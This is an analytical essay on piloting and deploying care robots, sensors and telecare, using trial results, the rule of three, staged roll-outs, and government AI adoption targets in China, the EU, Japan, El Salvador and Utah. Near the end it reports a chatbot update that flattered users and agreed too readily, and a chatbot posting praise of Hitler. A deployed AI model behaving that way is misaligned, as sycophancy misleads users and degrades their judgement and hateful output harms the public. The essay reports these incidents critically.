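*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026) compared one and three sessions a week with the seal over a month, among 85 people with dementia in six group homes. Carers reported significantly less burden with three sessions. The residents' symptoms also improved more, but that difference could be due to chance.

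In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) combined the results of randomised trials of social robots published between 2015 and 2024. They found 34 reports with 2,476 participants, including older people, children in hospital and children with autism. Only 14 of the reports were about older people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. They expressed each effect in standard deviations to combine trials that had used different scales.

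| Outcome | Trials | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological and behavioural symptoms | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 |

Positive numbers favour the robot. Only the first result is statistically significant, and leaving out almost any one of the six trials makes it non-significant. The researchers estimated that the effect on that outcome in a new setting could range from slight harm to large benefit. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for the first outcome and very low for the others, and concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use of the robot.

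The average effect can also be close to zero when some people benefit and others don't. In a Norwegian trial, Paro improved quality of life only among residents with severe dementia. In one group in a Spanish trial, people who had Paro sessions at a day centre ended up with a lower quality of life than those who had none.

The results for loneliness look better, but there are few controlled studies. *Wired for companionship* (2025) combined 19 studies and found a large reduction in loneliness, but only eight of them had a control group. Without one, researchers can't separate the robot's effect from the pleasure of taking part in a study and being visited by its staff. *Digital bridges to social connection* (2025) found a benefit from robotic pets but none from conversational robots, based on two studies of each. One of the two studies of conversational robots was about younger people with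 mental health problems, so it is weak evidence about older people.

### England's three million

England ran one of the largest trials of technology in people's homes, the Whole System Demonstrator, and the government announced a plan to spread the technology before researchers had published their findings. The trial tested two kinds of technology. With *telehealth*, patients with diabetes, lung disease or heart disease take measurements such as blood sugar at home and send the results to a nurse. *Telecare* uses sensors to raise an alarm after a fall or another danger in the home, much like the monitoring devices in Japan and China.

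In December 2011 the Department of Health's *Whole System Demonstrator Programme* gave the first headline results, which were that telehealth, if used correctly, could cut emergency admissions by 20% and deaths by 45%. It also estimated that at least three million people could benefit from telehealth and telecare, although all the headline figures were for telehealth. The department planned to work with industry to reach them, in a campaign called Three Million Lives. According to Meek (2011), writing in the trade press that month, the department insisted that the number was "not a national target or a government guarantee of delivery". Industry would be responsible for creating the market.

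The full results came out over the next few years. *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 21 June 2012) covered 3,230 patients. Within a year, 4.6% of those with telehealth had died, compared with 8.3% of those without, which matches the department's 45%. But the researchers warned that emergency admissions in the comparison group had risen soon after the trial began, perhaps because of how the trial recruited patients. This would make telehealth look better than it was. The saving in hospital costs, about £188 per patient, was small enough to be due to chance.

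The telecare results followed in February 2013, 14 months after the announcement. Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services*, found that 46.8% of people with telecare went into hospital within a year, compared with 49.2% of those without it. This difference could be due to chance, and telecare did not significantly change the use of social care. The trial's researchers also sent questionnaires to 1,189 telecare participants from 204 general practices (*Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*, 2026) and found at most small gains in quality of life.

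The trial's economists calculated that telecare cost about £297,000 for each extra year of life in full health, while the National Health Service normally pays no more than £30,000. *Cost-effectiveness of telehealth in people with social care needs* (Henderson, Knapp and colleagues, 2012) notes that supporters of telecare and telehealth had argued the technology would save money.

The trial is also good evidence that telecare did not cause many more people to go to hospital, because the trial was large enough to have detected a big increase. But it lasted only a year, and hospital records would not show whether relatives visited less often once a sensor was in place.

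The department had good reason to act quickly on telehealth, given the reduction in deaths, but it was a mistake to include telecare in the three million before the telecare results were available.

### Comparing Chinese cities

China's robot pilot is due to end in 2027. Some of its projects will compare conditions before and after the robot arrives, but frail people tend to decline with or without a robot, so a useful one could look harmful. A product could also look useful if a company recruits people just after an illness, because many of them would have recovered anyway.

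Researchers can learn more from the model districts for smart elderly care that the government selected over the previous decade. The China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study interviews the same people aged 45 and over every few years, so economists can measure how much older people's health changed in the chosen places and subtract the change elsewhere. This method, *difference-in-differences*, works if health in both groups of places would otherwise have changed at the same rate. That is doubtful here, because officials chose places that had strong companies and could show visible results, and those places may already have been improving faster.

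Even a well-made comparison measures the effect of living in a chosen city, not the effect of having a device. Suppose one older resident in 50 gets a sensor, and average well-being among the city's older residents rises by one point on a 100-point scale. If the sensors caused the whole rise, users must have gained 50 points on average. Something else, such as a new canteen or clinic, is much more likely to have helped. The method is also unsuited to finding harm, because serious injuries to a few dozen users would barely change the average for a city of several million.

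### Surveillance, deception and human contact

Trials can't settle every objection to these devices, because some critics think that giving a person a device can wrong her even if it makes her feel better.

The first concern is surveillance. A bed sensor records when a resident sleeps and gets up, and a carer who knows that she is sitting up can go and tell her to lie down again. Defenders reply that the alternatives are often worse, because a home without sensors may use restraints or open her door several times a night. Two findings support this reply. Homes with more monitoring robots use restraints less, and the 15 households that tried GiraffPlus did not find it intrusive, though they had agreed to take part in a study.

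In the 2018 Japanese survey, 26.0% of homes with monitoring devices said they checked the resident's own wishes when using them, compared with 54.9% of homes with lifting machines that staff don't wear. Some homes may have asked relatives instead, and some residents could not have answered, but dementia alone does not easily explain the difference between the devices. Homes seem to ask less often about the device that is easier to use without permission, since a resident can protest when a machine starts to lift her but may not know about the sensor in her room.

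The second objection is that companion robots deceive people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people benefit significantly from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is. One reply is that the comfort is real, and that few people object when a person with dementia hugs a teddy bear. The Australian trial strengthens this reply, because a switched-off seal did almost as much for residents' mood as a working one, so if the robot deceives them, an ordinary toy does too. The reply works less well for a robot that talks, because it can tell a resident that it missed her.

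Critics also worry that giving adults robot pets treats them like children. Moyle's team interviewed 20 relatives of residents in the trial, and Reuters Health's *Families of dementia patients see positive effect of social robot seal* reports that the families did not find the robot demeaning and enjoyed seeing their relative talk to it. This is useful evidence, but relatives may be relieved to see any sign of pleasure, and a resident might be embarrassed by something her family enjoys. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* (2025), a review of the wider field, notes that very few of the studies it covers discussed ethics.

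The residents' own views are harder to collect, but the Australian trial gave them a say. They or their next of kin gave written consent at the start, and an assistant asked the resident for verbal consent before every session. Residents in the Paro group had an average of 25.8 of the 30 sessions. Illness may explain some of the missed sessions, but most residents were evidently willing to have the seal most of the time. A care home could easily ask residents in the same way before bringing out a robot.

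The third concern is that machines will replace people. Supporters often claim that devices both make care more efficient and improve residents' well-being, which the review *Increasing efficiency and well-being* (2023) calls the "double-benefit argument". Whether both happen depends largely on how the home uses the time it saves. Staff at the nursing home in the eye-movement study apparently spent some of it talking to the resident. But some Japanese carers visit residents' rooms less often now that they have monitoring devices, and those visits may be most of the company that a resident with no family nearby gets.

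Some residents come to depend on the robot as well. *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care* reports interviews with care professionals, one of whom described a resident who "won't let go" of a robotic cat to anybody else. The home was trying to get more of the cats. Staff in the study thought each resident should have their own pet robot, as they would a real pet. A home that borrows one robot for a three-month trial should therefore decide beforehand what it will do for residents who don't want to give it back.

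## What can a pilot reveal, and when is deploying first defensible?

Suppose a company in the Chinese pilot puts a robot in 200 homes for six months, the minimum for a home product, and nobody is seriously hurt. Even this result, the best a trial of that size could produce, would be compatible with thousands of serious injuries if a million households then bought the robot.

### What 200 homes without an injury can show

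Let p be the probability that the robot seriously injures someone in a given household within six months. If what happens in one household does not affect the others, the probability that all 200 escape injury is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. With a risk of 2%, fewer than two such trials in a hundred would end without an injury, so a clean record makes a risk that high hard to believe. Statisticians usually set the limit at the risk that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

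(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 200 × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/200, or 1.5%. The same steps give 3/n for n households, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read reports of operations without complications.

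The real risk may be zero, since 1.5% is only the highest risk that fits the result. But at 1.5%, a million homes would have 15,000 injuries in six months. To rule out a risk above 1 in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 households without an injury. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule another way: if a rare event has not happened to any of the first n patients, it could quite possibly happen to three of the next n.

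The limit also assumes that the company hears about every injury. If an injury has a probability r of reaching the record, a clean record limits only p × r, the risk of a recorded injury, so the limit on p rises to 3/(n × r). HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* found that American home health agencies had not reported 55% of the serious falls that put their patients in hospital. The last column of the table applies that rate.

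| Users with no recorded injury | Highest plausible risk | Highest plausible risk if 55% of injuries go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 31% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.22% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.022% |

A simple correction for missing reports won't work, because the reporting rate varies so much. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, a study of 98,669 hospital stays after serious falls in American nursing homes, found that homes had reported 60% of them, ranging from 33% among the homes that reported least to 94% among those that reported most. Reporting on devices may be worse. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 surveys of health workers, all but one of them from India, and found that 94% agreed that reporting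 incidents with medical devices makes patients safer, but only 17% had ever reported one. Some of the others will never have seen an incident. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* lists other reasons for not reporting, such as fear of blame and uncertainty about what counts as an incident.

If a pilot's users are frail, a record with no serious falls should raise doubts. American nursing homes report an average serious-fall rate of 3.4%, according to The Washington Times (2025), and they leave out many falls. At that rate, about seven of 200 residents would have a serious fall whatever devices they used, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 1,000. People in private homes may be fitter, but a record with no serious falls would still suggest that the company had chosen unusually healthy users or had not heard about the falls.

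If the company records seven falls, it has to work out whether the robot caused any of them. A robot that raised the rate by half would lead to about ten falls instead of seven, a difference that often arises by chance. Researchers would need about 2,200 people with the robot and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

Three further limits apply:

- The rule of three requires independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, but the households may not be independent. One faulty software update could reach all 200 robots on the same night.
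- The average may hide the people most at risk. If only 20 of the 200 users have dementia, the limit for people with dementia is 13.9%.
- Six months of use can't reveal a harm that takes a year to develop, such as a worn joint in a lifting arm or a family that gradually stops visiting.

The rules of the Chinese pilot weaken the evidence further, because a company can be removed after an accident. If 32 robots each injured someone in 1% of households, each would have a 13% chance of getting through 200 households without an injury, so about four would finish with a clean record by luck. The ministries could then promote those four, even though they were as dangerous as the roughly 28 that had been removed.

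### Why results fade after a pilot

Much of the best evidence on how pilots mislead comes from research on government policies, not devices. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) collected 19,812 Chinese government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 experiments in which ministries tried out a policy, such as carbon trading or disaster insurance for farmers, in some places before deciding whether to extend it. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025 has the same three main findings.

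First, the trial sites were unusually favourable. In 80.7% of the experiments, the chosen sites were richer on average than the places left out, whereas random selection would have produced this about half the time. China's planning commission had asked for "fairly representative" sites. The bias was smaller when the central government assigned the sites than when local governments could volunteer. Participation in the robot pilot is also voluntary.

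Officials also worked harder on a policy while it was on trial. Each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant area by more than 5%, but there was no such increase in other places when the policy went national. Local politicians had a personal reason to make the trials work, because their chance of promotion was 22.3% higher after a successful experiment, with no comparable gain after a failed one.

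Finally, the central government did not fully allow for these advantages when it judged the results. The researchers tested this using increases in land income caused by changing interest rates and terrain that is easy to build on. Neither affects whether a policy works. If a trial county's land income doubled for these reasons, the policy's chance of becoming national rose by 2.9 percentage points. Once policies spread beyond the trial sites, their average effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller.

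The 74% can't be applied to robots, because it measures the effect of public policies on growth, not safety. But a company can give a product trial the same advantages. It can choose households near its office that have good wireless coverage and a daughter who likes gadgets, and send an engineer the same afternoon when something breaks. A care home in a poor county that buys the robot in 2028 may have only a telephone number to call for help.

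British pilots have had the same problem. *Policy experimentation*, an overview of the research, describes a study of pilots under the Labour governments from 1997. The study found that ministers mostly wanted to show off the approaches they already preferred, and gave the pilots extra resources that improved their chances of success.

A programme can also give misleading results if it counts completion as success. In the robot pilot, a machine that someone switches on once a week may meet the usage rule.

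Some pilots lead governments to change course. About 46% of the experiments in Wang and Yang's data never became national policy, although officials rarely cancelled one openly. Yang and Yang (2026), in *What determines the success or failure of policy experiments?*, interviewed 127 people involved in health reform pilots in 23 Chinese counties and found that officials had expanded some pilots and adjusted or suspended others. But many pilots were never meant to be tests. According to *Policy experimentation and innovation as a response to complexity*, most Chinese policy experiments are a way for local governments to solve problems within a national framework, and few are controlled trials. Choosing capable partners makes sense if the aim is to get a machine working, but it becomes a mistake when officials later use the result as evidence that the machine is safe for everybody.

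### Designs that teach more

Allocating robots by lottery is one of the cheapest ways to improve a pilot. If 400 households want a robot and the company has 200, it can draw lots and give the rest theirs six months later. The company needs no extra robots, and until then researchers can compare two groups that differ only by chance. Researchers used Japan's subsidy lottery to do this with existing staffing records (*Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care*). A pilot could also compare hospital admissions, which would show falls that the company never heard about. Two groups of 200 would still be too small to reveal a rare injury, but they could show whether the robot makes much difference to sleep, mood or the carer's workload.

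A lottery leaves some people without the device, at least for a while. If officials think that is unfair to care homes, they can give the device to every home but choose the order at random. For example, five of 20 homes could start each quarter, and researchers could compare homes that have the device with those still waiting. This *staggered roll-out* can't show long-term effects well, because soon every home has the device and none is left for comparison.

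Chinese policy experiments run in waves, with 1,374 rounds across the 633 experiments, but officials choose who goes first. One reform gave counties more control over their budgets, and the first counties to join were much richer than average. Richer counties benefited, but economic growth in poorer ones worsened after they joined. Wang and Yang calculated that extending the reform to every county would have had no net effect, even though the first wave alone would have looked like a success.

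The most important protection for users is a *stopping rule*, which fixes in advance what result will halt the trial. Suppose the trial pauses if the robot causes a serious injury in two of the first 50 households. If the risk of such an injury is 5% per household, the trial would pause 72% of the time, compared with 9% of the time if the risk is 1%. The rule should be set beforehand because, after the second injury, a company with 150 more units to place will look for reasons to dismiss it as a coincidence. The pause should lead to an investigation rather than automatic removal, or the company will have a reason to hide the second injury.

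A government can also limit how fast a deployment grows. If n households have used a device without a serious injury, the highest plausible risk is 3/n per household. Expanding to ten times as many households would then lead to at most about 30 injuries, whatever the value of n. A company could start with 200 households, expand to 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000, spend six months at each stage, and offer the product to a million households after two years. Going straight from 200 to a million would risk up to 15,000 injuries. The slower path takes about 18 months longer, and someone has to review the results at each stage and approve the next.

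### The case for deploying first

Eighteen months is a long time for someone who needs help now. Suppose a bed sensor would prevent a serious fall in 1% of homes every six months. Delaying the sensors by six months in a million homes would then mean 10,000 serious falls that they could have prevented. A regulator who counts only the injuries a device might cause will nearly always decide to wait, and nobody will hold the regulator responsible for those falls. According to SMM's translation of the Chinese notice, the ministries started their pilot partly to relieve the shortage of care staff. That shortage does harm every night that one carer has to look after 40 people.

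Some dangers also become visible only when many people use a product. One example is portable bed rails, which people fix to an ordinary bed to avoid falling out. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Adult Portable Bed Rails* (2023), a rule from the American consumer product regulator, 284 people died between 2003 and 2021 after getting trapped, typically with the neck against the rail. Most of the people in the regulator's incident reports were 70 or older, and about half of the incidents happened at home. Americans bought about 180,000 of these rails in 2021. If sales were similar in other years, there was roughly one such death for every 12,000 rails sold. At that rate, the chance of a death in a trial of 200 rails would have been less than 2%.

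No committee could have found this risk by running a slightly larger pilot. Thinking harder beforehand might have helped, since a gap between a rail and a mattress is not a mysterious hazard, but prediction has limits. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015), a philosopher of technology, argues that introducing a new technology is always partly a social experiment, because surprises remain after every reasonable attempt to foresee the effects. He draws on three earlier writers:

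- Karl Popper wanted reformers to try changes in a limited part of society and learn from their mistakes.
- Charles Lindblom argued that governments have too little information to plan comprehensively and do better with small steps.
- Aaron Wildavsky thought that efforts to prevent predicted risks often weaken a society's ability to cope with unexpected ones.

Review can also be slow or serve the wrong interests. European projects sometimes lost more than a year when an ethics board froze recruitment. Officials who choose trial sites may favor places where they have ties. Wang and Yang found that when a new minister had previously worked full-time in a province, the ministry assigned 28.8% more experiments there. Central control can also suppress useful ideas. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) report in *Laboratories of Autocracy* that tighter control from Beijing since 2013 has made local governments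 adapt policies less, often at an economic cost.

These are good arguments for starting to use a device before every doubt is settled, but much weaker ones for setting a large target with a deadline. Popper and Lindblom wanted small steps, and a target of 200 homes is a small step only if it doesn't lead straight to a million. Showing that a device works also takes larger studies, because a trial too small to rule out a 1% risk of injury is too small to demonstrate a 1% reduction in falls. England's government included telecare in its plan for three million users before its own trial found no clear benefit.

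### Can anyone undo it?

The order of deployment and review matters so much because of *Collingridge's dilemma*, named after the philosopher of technology David Collingridge. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it is often so well established that changing it is slow and expensive. Deploying first helps only with the lack of knowledge. A small, closely watched deployment lets people learn what the technology does while it is still easy to change, whereas a fast one with a big target mainly makes it hard to change sooner.

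Bed rails show how long the second half can last, even for a simple product that costs about $50. In 2013, a woman whose mother had died in one joined 62 organisations in petitioning the regulator to ban the rails or set a mandatory standard. The regulator put off its decision in 2014 and 2015 to let a standards body write a voluntary standard, which came out in 2017. When the regulator's staff tested rails on the market, none complied. The mandatory standard followed in 2023. *Outrage of the Month*, by Public Citizen, a campaign group that had also petitioned the regulator, counts 144 reported deaths from 2013 to 2020. The regulator estimated that the new rule would bring benefits of up to $298 million a year at a cost of about $2 million. According to CPSC (2023), the rule applies only to rails made after it took effect, so older ones can stay on people's beds.

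This case also shows that the harm from slow review depends on when the review happens. Delay before sale can keep a useful device from people who need it, while delay after sale can leave a dangerous one in their homes. The regulator learned of most bed-rail incidents from death certificates and coroners' or medical examiners' reports, so it did not have to rely on manufacturers to report them. A robot injury would be harder to spot this way unless the doctor knew that a robot had been involved.

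Some uses of care technology are much easier to reverse than others. Staff can take away a robot seal, although a resident who has become attached to it may suffer, and they can remove a bed sensor in minutes. But a home that has let three night carers go because of the sensors can't easily hire them back, especially in a country with a shortage of carers, which is also what makes fast deployment attractive.

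### Who agreed, and who gets hurt?

Van de Poel thinks individual consent cannot be the main test for new technologies because it is often impossible to identify everyone affected, each person would have a veto, and nobody can describe risks that are still unknown. His 16 conditions for acceptable experiments replace it with approval by a democratically legitimate body, and also require that the people affected be informed, have influence over the experiment and be able to leave it.

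His reasons apply better to nuclear power than to bed sensors. Everyone who lives near a reactor shares its risks, whereas the main risk from a lifting robot falls on the person in the sling, whom the home can identify. She can refuse without preventing anyone else from using the robot. A company can also tell her that only 200 people have tried the machine and that some of its risks are unknown. The practical reasons for doing without consent therefore mostly don't apply in care, except when a resident can't decide for herself.

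Van de Poel requires that an experiment exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or benefit them in particular. Excluding people with dementia from trials of devices meant for them would mean that the devices are first tested on buyers, with nobody monitoring the effects. Extra protection is better, and could include someone outside the care home who can refuse on the resident's behalf, and a rule that staff take the device away if it distresses her, even if her relatives have consented to its use.

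Early deployment often benefits people who don't bear its risks. The company gains sales and data, the government may save money on staff, and later users get a better machine. The first users may benefit too, but they are the ones who get hurt if the machine fails. Medical research has the same imbalance and deals with it by limiting the risk, asking for consent and paying for injuries. Van de Poel also asks for compensation when harm can't be reversed. A company could insure its first 200 users before it installs anything, and the premium would give the ministries some indication of how risky the insurer thinks the machine is.

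### When the case holds

Deploying before a full review of use is defensible if all these conditions hold:

1. There is real evidence that people are being harmed by waiting, and that this type of device reduces the harm.
2. The company has already done the tests that don't need frail people, such as tests of batteries, software and crushing force.
3. The home can remove the device and return to its earlier routine, so it keeps its staff until the results are in.
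4. Each user, or someone independent who speaks for her, has agreed and can withdraw without losing any care.
5. The number of users grows in stages, and somebody who gains nothing from the expansion decides whether each stage may begin.
6. Researchers count injuries from records that the company doesn't control, such as hospital admissions, and a stopping rule is already in place.
7. Anyone who is injured receives compensation.

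Care-record software meets these conditions easily, provided the home protects the data. A bed sensor can meet them in a home that keeps its night rounds, but it fails the third condition once the home has cut its night staff. A robot that spoons food into the mouth of someone who can't turn away needs much more caution. During the first meals, a carer should be beside the person, ready to stop the machine, even though this saves no staff time.

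## What does this imply for government targets on frontier AI?

China, the EU and Japan have set goals for how widely people and companies should use AI, and El Salvador has agreed to put a chatbot in its public schools. The economy-wide goals do not count frontier AI separately, so a shop that forecasts its sales with simple machine learning and a bank whose agents run on a frontier model can both count as AI users. The goals still affect frontier AI, because general chatbots and agents are the easiest way for many organisations to start using AI.

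### The official goals

China has set the highest targets. Its State Council called for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 (*Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, August 2025). The devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. The council did not specify what the 90% is a share of. If officials count new phones, manufacturers can reach the target by putting an AI model in every phone they sell, but it will be much harder to reach if officials count people who regularly use an agent.

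The council also wants to expand uses including emotional comfort and companionship, care for older people, childcare, help for disabled people, and virtual teachers, so many of the intended users are vulnerable. Officials are supposed to improve AI laws, ethical codes and the existing system of security assessments, and to guard against bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These instructions have no numbers or dates.

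Sector plans followed, including the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* and the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. In manufacturing, the government will select 1,000 benchmark companies, much as it once selected model districts for elderly care. China's rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026, almost 11 months after the council promoted companionship as a use of AI.

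The EU's best-known target, set by a 2022 decision, is for 75% of businesses to use at least one of cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030. It is often misquoted. The World Economic Forum (2024), for example, described it as a target for 75% of businesses to use AI. A company that rents its accounting software online can count towards the target without using any AI, much as a Japanese care home counts with one tablet.

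The share of EU businesses that use AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026). In 2024, the forecast for 2030 was only 17%. Use grew by 6.5 percentage points in the last year, but would have to grow by 11 points a year for AI alone to reach 75% by 2030. The Commission plans to review the whole programme later in 2026 and may propose different targets.

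The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) added about €1 billion and an "AI first" policy, under which companies and public bodies should consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve, while weighing its benefits and risks. The strategy's most specific safeguards are in healthcare. New screening centres will test AI tools on real patients and check how well they work locally, and a network of experts will write guidelines for monitoring them after deployment. For most other uses, the EU relies on the AI Act, but it has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

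Japan also had percentage targets for AI use, at least in a draft. Kyodo News (2025) reported that the government wanted to raise the share of people who use generative AI from about 25% to 50%, and eventually to 80%. The share who had ever used it was 26.7% in Japan, 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct*. Neither target appears in the English translation of the plan the cabinet adopted that December, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), in which the Government of Japan promises only "appropriate benchmarks". In July 2026 the cabinet's successor plan, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), set the aim that almost all citizens should use AI routinely, but gave no date for reaching it.

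Japan had probably passed the draft's first step by then. In February 2026, 55% of people aged 10 or over were using generative AI, according to 客观日本's *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成 AI調査* (2026), a news report on a survey for the government's consumer commission. The earlier 25% figure comes from a different survey, so the growth is uncertain. The first plan was only two months old, so it can't explain much of the growth, and most people who started using AI did so without a government programme.

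The same survey questioned 1,442 users in more detail. Of these, 57% thought AI had improved their lives and 1.5% thought it had made them worse, while about 60% worried that it could weaken people's ability to think. These results are weak evidence about harm, because the survey left out anyone who had given up AI after a bad experience.

The Japanese government has encouraged a spirit of "trying first", and its own staff are among the first to try. About 180,000 government employees are using AI through a government platform. They are adults at work, who can complain to a manager if the system fails. The plans also include safeguards for the public:

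- The first plan called for roughly doubling the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models.
- The second promises advice for people harmed by AI and measures to protect young users.
- A 2026 amendment to the privacy law allows organisations to pass on personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar statistical work. Penalties apply if they break the conditions.

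### Grok in El Salvador's schools

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced an agreement with El Salvador's government to bring its chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. Grok would follow the national curriculum and adapt to each pupil's pace. The partners also planned to develop methods, datasets and rules for the responsible use of AI in classrooms, so they would be working out the rules during the rollout, as in China's robot pilot.

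The announcement did not describe a smaller trial or an independent review. The education ministry may have made its own checks, but parents could not have learned from the announcement what they were.

Two incidents gave good reason to want a review. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours. In January 2026, a month after the school agreement, regulators in several countries opened investigations because people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Neither incident happened in a school, and a school version can have stricter filters. But a ministry would still need to know who approves each change before it reaches pupils, and how quickly a school can switch the chatbot off.

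Estonia planned a national programme that started with fewer and older pupils. In February 2025 it announced that it would work with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and begin that September with 3,000 teachers and about 20,000 pupils in two upper-secondary years. Other pupils would follow a year later. However, 20,000 is still a large first group, and an expansion whose date is already set can go ahead regardless of the first year's results.

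### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 the American state of Utah began a much narrower deployment. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients who have not seen a doctor. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. For the next 400 patients, doctors review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a sample every week.

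If doctors find no bad prescriptions among the first 100, the rule of three puts the highest plausible error rate at 3%, and if they find none among the first 500, it falls to 0.6%. That standard is reasonable for acne creams, because a patient who gets the wrong one can usually stop using it, but it would be a poor one for insulin.

The weekly sample is the weaker part because it is slow to catch a change, though it is good for confirming that a stable system is still working. If doctors check 20 prescriptions a week and a new fault affects 1% of all prescriptions, there is an 18% chance that the fault appears in the first week's sample, and it takes about 15 weeks for that chance to reach 95%. The system should therefore go back to full approval whenever the company substantially changes the model.

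The number of patients treated is also a weak reason, on its own, to loosen supervision. If a doctor corrected 20 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 101st patient should not be treated without approval. Each stage needs a maximum error rate as well as a number of patients. The doctors need checking too, because someone who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may hardly read the next one. Staff in Japanese care homes similarly relied too much on devices. The state could insert a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to see whether the doctors notice.

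### The five questions

| | Number and date | Who receives money | What somebody must show first | Who can stop it | What officials measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | AI companies, through public funds and purchasing | Security assessments for some services | Regulators, under separate rules | Spread of devices and agents |
| EU | 75% of businesses by 2030, for cloud, big data or AI | Projects that develop or introduce AI | Compliance with the AI Act, much of it postponed | National regulators, for uses the act covers | Share of businesses using each technology |
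| Japan | "Almost all citizens", no date | Small companies that buy AI, among others | No general check before use | Agencies can investigate and advise; other laws still apply | Benchmarks to be chosen |
| Grok in El Salvador | Over 1 million pupils in two years | Payment terms not in the announcement | No trial or review in the announcement | The government or xAI | Schools and pupils reached |
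| Utah's acne pilot | No target; supervision changes at 100 and 500 patients | Nolla Health, which runs the service | A doctor's approval, for the first 100 patients | The state; the doctor, for each early prescription | Doctors' reviews of prescriptions |

The entries for China, the EU and Japan cover whole economies, so it would be unreasonable to expect one check for all of them. An office that uses AI to translate emails doesn't need an ethics committee. The entry for El Salvador is more worrying because the government chose a particular product for particular children and could have set conditions in a single contract.

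### What carries over from care devices

Funding can probably speed up AI adoption as quickly as it persuaded care providers in Japan to join a data-sharing system, which they did in large numbers once wage support depended on it. The EU may soon be able to use funding in a similar way. Under its proposed next long-term budget, reforms and investments in national plans should contribute to the Commission's digital recommendations to each country. The effect on AI will depend on whether those recommendations reward useful results or only a higher share of users.

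Deployment through a school system can be even faster than deployment through a subsidy. Japan's government has to persuade thousands of care homes one at a time, but a ministry that runs the public schools can sign one agreement for all of them. Teachers and pupils don't have to choose the product, so a lack of demand will not slow deployment.

User numbers can hide results in schools, as they do in care homes. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT, with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only textbooks and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17%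 lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor version largely avoided this loss.

A ministry that counted active pupils or homework marks would have judged both chatbots a success. The experiment used a 2023 model over a few lessons, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems. A better model could make the problem worse, because it would answer more homework questions correctly.

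Standards arrive late for AI too, which is one reason the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Those duties cover some school uses, such as marking exams, but may not cover a chatbot that only explains fractions, even if a lonely pupil talks to it every night.

### What is different about AI

A chatbot can change for every user overnight, whereas a lifting robot that has worked safely in 200 homes is the same machine in the 201st, apart from its software. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

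The update could reach far more people in three days than China's robot pilot is likely to reach in two years. Evidence from a pilot therefore no longer applies once the model changes. User satisfaction can also mislead, because the people in the small trial liked a model that the company later judged harmful.

Uses are also harder to predict. A bed sensor detects whether someone has left bed, and testers can list most of the ways it might fail. A pupil who gets a chatbot for mathematics can also ask it about a diet, a quarrel with her father or how to hide a bruise. A review of how well it teaches mathematics would provide almost no evidence of how it handles those conversations. A school can restrict the chatbot to school subjects, but that may make it less useful, and pupils can still open a general chatbot on their phones.

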